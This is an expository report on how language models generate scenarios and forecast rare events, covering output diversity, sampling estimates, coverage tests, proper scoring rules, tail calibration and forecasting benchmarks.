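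Researchers at UNSW Business School used AI-written scenarios in seven runs of an executive MBA course and more than a dozen consulting sessions. They describe a manufacturer that had only bland "business as usual" stories about its supply chain until it used AI to recast them as a year-long geopolitical blockade. The model could evidently write a tail scenario once someone wanted a worst case. The researchers also suggest scoring each scenario from 1 to 5 on probability and on three other criteria, then adding up the scores. This weights scenarios by probability, but only coarsely. A 2% event and a 0.02% event would presumably both score 1 on probability, and a near-certain event would score only four points more.

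*Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (Soru and Marshall, 2025) provides a rare test of numerical probabilities for events that a model itself proposed. Soru and Marshall's system generated 150 forecasts on 15 topics in February 2024, and they checked in October which had come true. To get a probability for each event, they averaged all the numbers GPT-4o might have written next, weighted by their token probabilities. They then used half of the valid forecasts to learn a correction and tested it on the other 72. The Brier score, here on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.186, against 0.236 for GPT-4o without these steps and 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

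Whether 0.186 is a good score depends on how many of the events happened. If a quarter did, someone who gave every event 25% would have scored almost the same, 0.1875. OpenAI released GPT-4o three months after the system had proposed the events, so the estimates may reflect later news. Soru and Marshall report no separate result for improbable events. They tested the probabilities given to the 150 events but did not check which major events of 2024 were missing from the list.

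### Why one model's answers resemble each other

Asking a model for scenarios repeatedly tends to produce similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. It converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 between pairs of models, so asking a second model may not add many new ideas.

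Some of this similarity is unavoidable. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that answers to the same request share a subject and a format even when their ideas differ. It found that 20 to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so the effect is real but smaller than the raw figures suggest. Neither study collected human answers to the same requests, so how much more repetitive models are than people is unknown.

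Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. Many other comparisons were rare, with 23 appearing in fewer than seven answers each. Most of these rare comparisons came from the 132 answers that gave several metaphors instead of one. Of the 37 comparisons in total, 26 appeared only in those answers, and the 617 answers with a single metaphor contained only 11.

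If scenarios behave like metaphors, asking for a list will produce outcomes further into the tail than asking hundreds of times for one story. That assumption is very uncertain, because five of the 15 models wrote most of the lists, and a metaphor for time can't turn out to be wrong the way a scenario can.

Much of the repetition seems to come from post-training, in which developers teach a model already trained on a huge body of text to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Jang and colleagues repeated the tests described earlier, in which models choose between options with set probabilities, on successive versions of OLMo-2, a model whose developers released every stage. The gap between the requested and actual shares, where 0 is a perfect match, grew from 0.24 before post-training to 0.32, 0.41 and finally 0.44. In another model family, a version trained on trillions more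 words and pieces of code, but not to follow instructions, did no worse than the original.

Users can raise a model's "temperature", a setting that makes its choice of words more random, but this helps little when one answer is far more likely than the others. Jang and colleagues calculate that getting a 70/30 split on one of their tasks would have required a temperature of about 17, but the highest setting available was 2.

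Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the problem to the people who rate answers during post-training. Raters tend to favour familiar text, so a model that learns from their ratings drifts towards typical answers. A toy calculation shows why this would affect the tail most. Suppose a model originally gives three scenarios 70%, 28% and 2% of the time, and training on the ratings squares these probabilities before they are rescaled to add up to 100%. The new figures are 86%, 14% and 0.07%, which makes the rarest scenario almost thirty times rarer than before.

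As *PRISM* (2026) describes, the practical result is that repeated samples return to the same few ideas, and rare but better answers become hard to find. The paper's main concern is mathematics and code, where someone can check whether a rare answer is correct. No one can check a scenario this way when it is written, and a user may not notice what is missing.

### Asking for several answers at once

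Verbalized sampling, the remedy that *Verbalized Sampling* proposes, requires no retraining. The user asks for several answers in one reply, each with a probability. In the version of the prompt that *Gacha Decoding* (2026) prints, this is the estimated probability "of this response given the input prompt", or how likely the model is to give that answer. The reply is easy to misread because it looks just like a weighted scenario set. A story about a deadly fungus might get 1% because people seldom write about fungi, whatever the risk of a fungal epidemic. To weight the scenarios, the user has to ask separately for the chance that each event will happen by a certain date.

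The probabilities may not be the reason the answers are more varied. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with simply asking for all the answers to a question. With up to 50 answers to each of a set of simple questions, GPT-4o covered 90% of the possible answers after the plain request and 84% after verbalized sampling. For a small Llama model, verbalized sampling did better, but only by about one percentage point. Calculating these percentages requires a complete list of correct answers, which nobody has for the future.

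In another approach, described in *Gacha Decoding*, the model first drafts a short plan at a higher temperature and then writes the full answer at the normal one. For the epidemic question, the plan could be a cause and a death toll, so the added randomness would vary the scenario rather than the wording. Developers can also alter the model itself. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores some of a model's layers to their state before post-training. In three model families, this produced more varied answers than the alternatives without losing precision, including when combined with verbalized sampling. It requires access to the model's parameters, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not provide for their main models.

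Scenarios can differ in many details without covering a wider range of outcomes. A hundred outbreak scenarios may each name a different virus and a different city where it first appears, yet all end with fewer than 10,000 deaths. Researchers therefore need to sort scenarios by outcome before counting them.

### How many samples would show a rare scenario?

Suppose each answer a model writes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of describing some catastrophe. A user who reads 200 independent answers has only an 18% chance (1 − 0.999^200) of seeing the catastrophe, and would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance.

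Physicists and chemists face a similar problem when they simulate events that almost never occur, and Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow one of their solutions. They steer the model towards the rare kind of output and then correct for the steering. Each sample counts in proportion to

correction = (probability under the original model) / (probability under the steered model)

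If the steering makes every text about the catastrophe 100 times more likely, each one counts as a hundredth of a text. Twenty such texts among 200 steered samples would then give an estimate of 20 × 0.01 / 200, or 0.1%. Without steering, 200 samples would probably have included no such texts.

Dorman and colleagues demonstrated the method on a very small model that writes children's stories, using it to look for rare outputs that were hard to read. Readability can be scored with a simple formula, but deciding whether a story describes a global catastrophe is harder. Users of commercial chatbots also usually lack the token probabilities that the correction requires.

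There is a simpler way to estimate how much a batch of samples has missed. Suppose researchers sort 200 scenarios into types, such as "influenza, under 10,000 deaths", and find 12 types that occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the British codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next scenario will be of a new type at

(types seen once) / (number of samples) = 12 / 200 = 6%

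To see why, suppose one of the 200 scenarios is removed at random, as a stand-in for the next one the model would write. Its type is missing from the other 199 only if that type appeared just once, which is true of 12 of the 200 scenarios.

The 6% is uncertain by about plus or minus two percentage points, and it depends on how finely the researchers sort the scenarios into types. If they treated every difference in wording as a new type, all 200 scenarios would be unique and the estimate would be 100%, so they should fix the types before they look at the results. The estimate is also a total for all the unseen types. It could consist of sixty types with a chance of one in 1,000 each, and the formula can't show whether any of them is a catastrophe.

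The Good–Turing estimate measures how likely the model is to produce a new type of scenario if asked the same question again, not what could happen in the world. A model that repeats the same three scenarios 200 times has no types that occur only once, so its estimate is 0%. If the estimate were used to measure coverage, the most repetitive model would therefore score best. It is useful for deciding when to stop sampling and change the prompt, as Barnett and colleagues did when they replaced ten broad themes with 50 specific harms.

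### Testing coverage against later events

We can only tell whether a set of scenarios covers what happens by comparing it with actual events. A fair test has to prevent people from changing the scenarios, the list of events or how the two are matched once the outcomes are known.

The researchers first choose a question and a period, such as which wars will start between six countries in the next five years. They collect scenario sets of equal size from a language model, from human planners and from a simple rule, such as assuming that the conflicts of the last five years will recur. They then freeze the sets by publishing them with a date. At the same time, they write down a rule for choosing the events to compare with the scenarios, which could be to include every conflict that passes 1,000 battle deaths in a named database. Without such a rule, people tend to remember the events that the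 scenarios got right.

When the period ends, judges compare each event with each scenario and decide whether the scenario describes it. The judges should not know whether a person, a model or the simple rule produced the scenario. Two judges should assess every pair independently, because they may disagree about what counts as describing an event. Mixing in decoys, which are similar events that did not happen, also helps. If the judges match a set of scenarios to eight of ten real events but also to seven of ten decoys, the scenarios are probably too vague to be useful. Judges will recognise famous events, so it is harder to hide which events are real than to hide the source of a scenario.

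To learn about the tail, the researchers would need to report coverage of the most severe events separately. A set of scenarios that described nine small conflicts but missed the one large war would still have 90% coverage overall.

None of the user studies above did this. The closest worked example comes from a system that is not a language model at all.

### Polyscene's three wars

Polyscene, which Abdelwahed and colleagues published in October 2026, is a rule-based planner. An analyst gives it a list of possible events, with the conditions each one requires and the effects it has. The program finds every outcome that a short chain of these events can produce and returns one scenario for each. It is not biased toward familiar outcomes, because it does not rank outcomes by likelihood.

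Abdelwahed and colleagues' main case covers six countries (China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States) and starts on 1 January 2021. They used a week of machine-coded news to classify each of the 15 pairs of countries as neutral, tense or hostile. They gave the program 65 kinds of action, from public statements to military attacks, and limited each scenario to five events. It produced eight outcomes, and across them five different pairs went to war. By January 2026, three of those five pairs had fought, and none of the other ten had.

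| Pair | Relations at the start | At war in a scenario | Fought by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran–Israel | Hostile | Yes | Yes |
| Iran–United States | Hostile | Yes | Yes |
| Iran–Ukraine | Hostile | Yes | No |
| Russia–Ukraine | Tense | Yes | Yes |
| Russia–United States | Tense | Yes | No |
| Russia–Israel | Tense | No | No |
| China–United States | Tense | No | No |
| The other eight pairs | Neutral | No | No |

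Five pairs chosen at random from the 15 would include all three wars only about 2% of the time, since 66 of the 3,003 possible choices contain all three.

But few people would choose at random. Seven pairs were already tense or hostile at the start, and all three wars came from those seven. Even a random pick of five from those seven would have included all three wars in 6 of 21 cases, or 29%. A reader of the news could have listed all seven pairs and covered every war. The chains of events improved on that list only by leaving out Russia–Israel and China–United States.

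Hindsight is a bigger concern. Abdelwahed and colleagues took one sensible precaution by using news from 2020 to set the cut-offs for "tense" and "hostile". The limit of five events also seems harmless, since a limit of four gives the same five pairs. However, they chose the six countries and wrote the rules after the wars had happened. The members of the United Nations form more than 18,000 pairs, and someone choosing a small group in 2020 might well have included India and Pakistan or left out Ukraine. Choosing a group that contains three of the wars that followed accounts for much of the result. The researchers present the comparison as an illustration rather than a standalone test.

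They also counted as a war any exchange in which both sides struck the other's forces or territory, including the two days of strikes between the United States and Iran in June 2025. But the program classified a pair as already at war at the start only if there were at least 280 reported uses of force by each side against the other within a week. If a stricter definition excluded the war between Iran and the United States, a random choice of five pairs would cover the remaining two wars about 10% of the time, compared with 2% for all three.

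The scenarios also missed much of what happened. Each one specifies which of the 15 pairs are at war at the end, and on a strict reading only one of the eight outcomes ever occurred, the one with Russia and Ukraine alone at war. When Iran and Israel exchanged strikes in 2024, Russia and Ukraine were still fighting, and no scenario had those two wars together. Nor did any scenario describe June 2025, when the wars between Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States overlapped. Some scenarios included a war that did happen but were wrong about how it started. The one with only Iran and the United States at war has Iran striking first, but the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites and Iran retaliated.

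In a second case, Abdelwahed and colleagues asked how trouble in the Suez Canal could affect a European manufacturer that gets its parts from Asia. The scenarios included the diversion of container ships away from the Red Sea, which began in December 2023. They missed its most serious effect on manufacturers, which was that Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted production at European plants in January 2024. No scenario could include a halt, because the program limits scenarios to five events and its rules let a factory stop only after six: a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock.

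This kind of gap could affect language models too. Disasters often require several things to go wrong in sequence, so any limit on a scenario's length removes some of the worst outcomes first. A user who asks a chatbot for five futures in two sentences each unintentionally sets such a limit. Unlike language models, Polyscene is also restricted to events that an analyst has entered. When drought reduced traffic through the Panama Canal, the shipping company Maersk moved some of its cargo across Panama by rail, but Polyscene could not include this because no one had entered a railway.

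### Why coverage needs weights

Longer limits and more scenarios improve coverage, which is a problem for the test because a language model can raise its coverage by listing every possibility or by being vague. With 15 pairs of countries, each at war or at peace, there are 2^15 = 32,768 possible combinations. A model could list them all in minutes, and the list would be certain to include the right one. A single vague scenario, such as "Tension between rival powers leads to fighting", covers every war in the table.

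Rules about the form of scenarios solve only part of this problem. Limiting the number of scenarios rewards vague ones. Researchers can also require every scenario to pass the clairvoyance test from the previous section, but a writer can still meet that requirement with very broad categories, such as "at least one new war somewhere in the world".

Assigning probabilities to the scenarios exposes both tricks. The vague scenario should get a probability close to 100%, which shows how little it rules out. The writer of the complete list has to divide 100% among 32,768 combinations. If the writer divides it equally, each combination gets 0.003%. Every pair is at war in half of the combinations, so the equal division implies a 50% chance of war between China and Israel, and that seven or eight of the 15 pairs will go to war.

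## How should forecasts of rare events be scored, and how many are needed?

Testers should grade a scenario's weight with a proper scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score, and gives forecasters the best expected score when they state their true belief. The distance between the probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, is not a proper score because it rewards forecasters for denying that rare events can happen. For example, a forecaster who believes that an epidemic has a 2% chance, and says so, will be off by 0.039 on average (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98). Saying 0% instead reduces the average distance to 0.02.

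Four such rules cover most needs. In the versions below, a lower score is better.

| Score | What it grades | Formula | Worked case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | A probability p, with y = 1 if the event happens and 0 if not | (p − y)² | A 2% event happens: (0.02 − 1)² = 0.96 |
| Logarithmic score | The probability p given to whatever happened | −ln p | A 2% event happens: −ln 0.02 = 3.91 |
| Pinball loss | A quantile q at level τ, with outcome y | τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, otherwise (1 − τ)(q − y) | The 95th percentile is 10 cm of rain and 14 cm falls: 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 |
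| CRPS | A whole distribution F, with outcome y | ∫ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz | 2 cm and 6 cm of rain are equally likely and 6 cm falls: 4 × 0.5² = 1 |

For a question with several possible outcomes, the Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the actual results (1 for the outcome that happened, 0 for the others), so it ranges from 0 to 2. Some researchers halve the total, which is one reason to be careful when comparing scores from different studies.

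The 95th percentile in the pinball example is the amount that rainfall has a 95% chance of staying below. If 8 cm had fallen instead of 14, the loss would have been 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. Each centimetre of rain above the forecast adds 19 times as much to the loss as each centimetre below it, so forecasting the true 95th percentile gives the lowest expected loss.

In the formula for CRPS (the continuous ranked probability score), F(z) is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome was at or below z and 0 otherwise. The expression inside the integral is therefore the Brier score for one threshold, and the integral adds up these scores over all thresholds. In the worked case, F(z) and 1{y ≤ z} differ only between 2 and 6 cm, where each centimetre adds 0.25.

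### What a tenfold error costs

A model could misjudge the probability of every rare event by a factor of ten and its average Brier score would hardly change. If an event has a 1% chance and a forecaster says 0.1%, the expected penalty for the error is the squared difference between the two probabilities, 0.009² = 0.000081. The penalty is the same for saying 1% when the true chance is 0.1%, or 50.9% for a fair coin. The steps that Soru and Marshall added to GPT-4o's forecasts improved its Brier score by 0.05, about 600 times that penalty.

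The logarithmic score is more sensitive. Its unit is the nat, which just means that it uses natural logarithms. Saying 0.1% when the truth is 1% has an expected cost of

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014 nats

The penalty is about 0.007 nats for the reverse mistake and only 0.00016 for saying 50.9% for a fair coin. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) gives the general rule that the penalty for a small error of a given size is proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)] under the logarithmic score but is the same for every p under the Brier score. The logarithmic penalty for such an error is therefore about 25 times as large at 1% as at 50%.

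The logarithmic score also penalises forecasters who overstate risks. If the true probability is 1%, forecasting 10% instead of 1% raises the expected penalty by 0.071 nats, about five times as much as forecasting 0.1% does.

No scoring rule can make up for a lack of events. MacKay calculates that on questions with even odds, a forecaster who is always ten percentage points off has only a 2% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities over 400 questions. Luck matters far more when events are rare. If 400 independent events each have a 1% chance, a forecaster who always says 0.1% has a 24% chance of beating one who correctly says 1% under the Brier score, and a 9% chance under the logarithmic score. If the true chance is instead 0.1%, the logarithmic score does worse. The forecaster who says 1% then wins 6% of the time, compared with 1% under the Brier score.

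The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty if an event forecast at 0% occurs, and the forecaster's average stays infinite however good their later forecasts are. MacKay's mathematics department at the University of York runs a tournament for predicting football results. After it switched to logarithmic scores, some players gave one result a 100% chance towards the end of the tournament and finished with an infinite penalty when they were wrong.

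Requiring a minimum probability in the forecast is safer than capping the penalty. The minimum could be 0.01% for every scenario, with the weights still adding up to 100%. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, shows that the score is no longer proper if it counts any probability below 0.1% as 0.1% when the event occurs. A forecaster who says 0% then loses no more than the cap if the event occurs and gains slightly if it doesn't, so anyone who believes the chance is below about 0.27% does best by saying 0%. The Brier score needs no minimum.

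### How many questions are enough?

The chance that none of n independent 1% events happens is 0.99^n, which drops below 5% at n = 299. A tester who sees no events in about 300 questions can therefore reject a rate of 1% at the usual 5% level. When no events occur, dividing 3 by the number of questions gives the approximate upper bound on the rate, so lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions.

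Even 300 questions without an event can't confirm a model's forecast of 0.1%, since the true rate could be almost ten times higher. With n questions, a single event raises the upper bound on the true rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester would then need about 4,700 questions instead of 3,000 to get the bound below 0.1%. If a model gives 1% to events that really have a 2% chance, a tester needs roughly 850 such forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the error.

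All these numbers assume that the events are independent, which extreme events often aren't. A severe pandemic would affect questions about deaths, unemployment, air travel and school closures all at once. If n questions fall into groups of m, and any two questions in the same group have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

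With 300 questions in 30 groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the effective number of questions is 300/3.7, or about 81. If no event happens, the upper bound is then about 3.7% instead of 1%. If all 300 questions belong to one group with a correlation of just 0.1, the effective number is below ten, and adding more questions to the group can't raise it above ten.

Forecasts of the same quantity can also overlap in time. If two economists forecast growth a year ahead in every quarter, a single surprise can affect several of their scores in a row. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) allows for this when testing whether one forecaster is better than another. It adds the covariances between neighbouring score differences to the variance, which usually widens the margin of error.

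The quickest way to collect thousands of rare events is to pick small ones that happen somewhere all the time, such as company bankruptcies or record temperatures at individual weather stations. But a model that is well calibrated on those may still be badly wrong about pandemics and wars.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Forecasts should be scored on quiet years as well as disasters, even though disasters matter most. Lerch and colleagues show that if only disasters count, the best strategy is to predict disaster every time. They call this the forecaster's dilemma, because a skilled forecaster who rightly gives most disasters a low probability will look bad whenever one happens. They mention the Italian earthquake scientists who stood trial for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six of them in 2012, and Italy's supreme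 court acquitted them in 2015.

Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the problem by comparing three forecasters on 10,000 simulated outcomes. One third of the variance in the outcomes is predictable and the rest is chance. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and how much is left to chance. The second knows only the long-run distribution and forecasts it every time. The "extremist" has the same information as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast.

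| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

Over all cases, the extremist is by far the worst, but on the highest 5% of outcomes the extremist beats even the perfect forecaster. (The next subsection explains the last column.)

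The same thing happened with real forecasts of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. A model whose parameters and volatility changed over time had a better average CRPS than a simpler one with fixed volatility (0.292 against 0.330 for forecasts one quarter ahead). But when Lerch and colleagues looked only at the weakest tenth or so of quarters, the simpler model scored slightly better. Its advantage in those quarters was much larger for forecasts a year ahead.

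Searching old chatbot answers for the model that gave the latest disaster the highest probability is a mistake because it selects cases by their outcome. A tester can instead select cases by the forecast, for example by taking every event to which a model gave a probability below 5% and counting how many happened. This is fine because no one knew the outcomes when the model made its forecasts.

### Scores that concentrate on the tail

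A tester can emphasize extremes and still use every case. Threshold-weighted CRPS does this by adding up the Brier scores only for thresholds above some high value r:

twCRPS = ∫ w(z) [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz, where w(z) = 1 if z ≥ r and 0 otherwise

*Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024), which uses the score to compare weather forecasts, points out that it penalizes missed extremes and false alarms, but gives no penalty when both the forecast and the outcome stay below the threshold. In the last column of the table, the score ranks the three forecasters correctly again. But the first two get almost the same score, so it barely reflects the value of the perfect forecaster's extra knowledge.

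Threshold-weighted CRPS also needs some outcomes above the threshold. With a threshold of 5 cm, the forecast that gave equal chances to 2 and 6 cm of rain scores 0.25 if 2 cm falls, while one that ruled out heavy rain scores 0, the best possible score. A forecaster who rules out heavy rain therefore stays ahead until some falls. Lerch and colleagues found the same effect in simulations with 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution. As they raised the threshold, their tests increasingly favoured a forecast whose tail was too light over a more accurate one. They conclude that weighted scores are in general not much better than ordinary ones at telling forecasters apart.

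CRPS can be infinite when a forecast has a fat tail. It adds up the squared exceedance probability above the outcome, and that sum is infinite for a power law with an exponent of 0.5 or less. Some of the exponents Corral fitted to epidemic deaths were this low. As with average deaths, capping the forecast at the world's population makes the score finite, but the far tail can still dominate it. Scoring the logarithm of deaths avoids this, because each tenfold increase then covers the same distance on the scale.

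### Tail calibration

A forecast can have a good average score and still get the tail wrong. Allen and colleagues cite a proof that, for any proper scoring rule, some forecast with the wrong tail has an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. They show that using several scores together doesn't solve the problem. Instead, they propose directly checking the forecast of how often outcomes exceed a high threshold t and how severe those outcomes are.

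The first check compares the number of outcomes above t with the number that the forecasts implied:

occurrence ratio = (outcomes above t) / (sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t)

For the second, each outcome y above t gets a position within the part of its forecast that lies above t:

z = [F(y) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)]

In the epidemic example from the first section, the forecast gave an 8% chance of more than 1 million deaths and a 2% chance of more than 10 million. With t at 1 million, an epidemic that killed 10 million would have z = (0.98 − 0.92)/0.08 = 0.75. This means that, according to the forecast, an epidemic that killed more than 1 million had a 75% chance of killing no more than 10 million. If the forecasts are right about severity, the values of z are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forecaster is tail calibrated if the occurrence ratio approaches 1 and the values of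 z approach an even spread as the threshold rises towards the highest possible outcome. In practice, testers can only check several high thresholds.

A single plot can show both checks. For each u between 0 and 1, it shows

R(u) = (outcomes above t with z ≤ u) / (sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t)

If the forecast tail is correct, the curve lies close to the diagonal R(u) = u. Suppose 1,000 forecasts each give a 2% chance of exceeding t, which implies 20 exceedances, but 30 occur. The curve then ends at 30/20 = 1.5 instead of 1, so extremes were 50% more common than forecast. If only 5 of the 30 have a z of 0.5 or less, the curve is at 5/20 = 0.25 when u = 0.5, instead of 0.5. The extremes therefore also tended to be more severe than forecast.

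Allen and colleagues applied the method to 81,548 one-day-ahead forecasts of rain and snow at 112 weather stations in central Europe. The original forecasts came from 51 runs of a weather model. Such a forecast gives zero probability to rain heavier than in the highest run, just as counting scenarios in 51 answers from a language model would give zero probability to anything that didn't appear. The researchers also used two statistical corrections to turn the runs into smooth distributions. One used a logistic curve, and the other a generalized extreme value distribution, which can have a much fatter tail.

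The logistic version's tail was much too light, but its average CRPS was about 1% better, so anyone judging by that score would have chosen it. The extreme value version was close to tail calibrated, but it failed the severity test at thresholds of 5 and 10 mm. At 15 mm it passed that test and narrowly failed the occurrence test. These tests also treated the forecasts as independent, although one storm can bring heavy rain to many stations on the same day.

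A forecaster can be tail calibrated without knowing anything about tomorrow's weather, by issuing the correct long-run distribution every day. To detect this, testers can group the cases by information that was available beforehand, such as the season or the state of an outbreak, and draw a separate plot for each group. This requires an even larger number of extreme events.

### What happens when models train for extremes

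If ordinary scores give too little weight to the tail, developers could train models on a score that gives it more. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, using three-day-ahead forecasts of wind speed at 124 British weather stations. They counted wind above 12.5 metres per second, roughly the top 2.5% of speeds, as extreme. They first trained three types of model, ranging from a simple statistical formula to neural networks, on ordinary CRPS. None reliably produced well-calibrated forecasts of extreme wind.

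They then added a penalty for poor tail calibration. In the simplest model, tail calibration improved by 65%, but overall calibration became 187% worse and CRPS 4.8% worse. The model's overall calibration was good to begin with, so despite the large percentage, the loss was smaller in absolute terms than the gain in the tail. Adding threshold-weighted CRPS instead improved tail calibration by 45%, worsened overall calibration by 14%, and barely changed CRPS. The trade-off isn't inevitable, because in one type of neural network threshold-weighted CRPS improved both kinds of calibration.

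Wessel and colleagues also trained the same neural network 100 times with different random starting points. The 100 versions had nearly identical CRPS and overall calibration, but some were reasonably well calibrated for extreme wind and others were far off. Two language models with the same average forecasting score could differ just as much in their calibration for extreme outcomes.

### Very small probabilities

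When probabilities are far below 1%, the relative error matters more than the difference, and underestimates may be much more harmful than overestimates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose the Shifted-Power Bregman loss for such cases. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

loss = ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

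The small shift ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. Ignoring ε, an estimate ten times too low gets the same penalty as one ten times too high when α = 1.5. When α = 2, the penalty for the low estimate is about 4.8 times as large as for the high one. For small probabilities, the logarithmic score behaves almost like α = 1, so exaggerating a 1% chance tenfold gets a larger penalty than understating it tenfold. Another setting gives extra weight to the rarest events.

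Parulekar and Liu designed the loss to score estimates of how often small language models, given random text, would choose a particular next token. The reference probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. With α = 1.5, their estimation method scored better than the strongest rival on two of three models and tied on the third. With α = 2, the rival scored better because it tended to overestimate. Which ranking to use depends on whether a missed danger or a false alarm is worse.

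Even in this artificial setting, the true probabilities were uncertain. They were estimated from about 4.3 billion random inputs, so an output with a one-in-a-billion chance would appear only about four times, which leaves a standard error of almost 50%. No one knows the true probability of a pandemic or a war. The basic loss still works as a proper score if the outcome, 0 or 1, replaces the true probability q. But the weights that make errors comparable across levels of rarity depend on the true probabilities, so testers can't use them for real events.

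### Scoring a whole scenario set

A weighted scenario set is a forecast with several possible outcomes, so a tester can grade all of it at once. The scenarios must be mutually exclusive. For example, "a new coronavirus spreads" and "an epidemic kills a million people" can both happen, so the scenarios could instead be possible causes of the decade's deadliest new epidemic. The tester adds "none of these" so that the weights can sum to 100% even if the list is incomplete. The score is the negative logarithm of the weight on the entry that happened.

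Here is an invented example with two models:

| Cause of the deadliest new epidemic | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| An influenza virus | 45% | 50% |
| A coronavirus | 25% | 35% |
| Another virus | 20% | 14% |
| None of these | 10% | 1% |

If the cause is influenza, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.69, so B does slightly better. If it is a fungus, A scores 2.30 and B scores 4.61. One fungal epidemic would cancel B's advantage from about 22 influenza epidemics. A model that left out "none of these" would have an infinite score for the fungus.

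The Brier score is less suitable because it also depends on how a forecaster divides the remaining probability among scenarios that didn't happen. MacKay illustrates this with a football match that Brazil wins. A forecast of 50% for a win, 30% for a draw and 20% for a loss gets a better Brier score than one of 55%, 45% and 0%, even though the second gave the actual result a higher probability. The logarithmic score uses only the probability given to what happened. It also gives the same total whether a tester scores a chain of events as a whole or step by step. In the earlier example of a failed harvest (10%) followed by export bans (60% after a failed harvest), the score for both happening is −ln 0.06 = 2.81, the sum of 2.30 for the harvest and 0.51 for the bans.

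Scores are comparable only if all the models give weights to the same list of scenarios. If model A had split influenza into two equally likely subtypes, the one that occurred would have had a weight of 22.5% and a score of 1.49 instead of 0.80, even though A's total weight on influenza was the same. A model could also score well by writing one obscure scenario and putting 99% on "none of these". The tester can prevent both problems by pooling the scenarios from all the models, merging duplicates and asking each model to weight the combined list. The scores then measure the quality of the weights, while the coverage test in the previous section measures which models listed the right scenarios.

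When the scenarios are ranges of one quantity, the logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the range that occurred. If 12 million people die, a model gets no credit for having put most of its probability on 1 to 10 million. A tester can give credit for near misses by adding up the Brier scores for the probability of passing each boundary, which is a simple version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

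As in the coverage test, the tester should publish the questions, the deadline and the source of outcomes beforehand, along with the choices that scoring requires:

- the exact prompt, and how to treat weights that don't sum to 100% or fall below the minimum
- the main score and, for quantities, the thresholds and whether to score deaths or their logarithm (a later section describes results that change sign between the Brier score and CRPS)
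- which questions count as one group because they share a cause
- a simple rival, such as a forecaster who always states the base rate
- how large a lead has to be before it counts as more than luck

The tester should also collect all the forecasts before the first outcome is known, and avoid giving a prize only to the winner. MacKay points out that players slightly behind near the end of a tournament can improve their chances of winning by exaggerating their forecasts, even under a proper scoring rule.

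## When a model says an event is unlikely, is it right?

On average, AI systems now answer yes-or-no questions about the future about as well as the best human forecasters. Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, a contest with 500 questions every two weeks. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, explains that half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and a program generates the rest from public data. One generated question was whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual. In October 2025 superforecasters still led, with an average Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5.

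By July 2026 that lead had nearly disappeared. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the leading AI system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, a gap this large in the superforecasters' favour would appear about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14 to 16%. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model read their reasoning before giving a final forecast.

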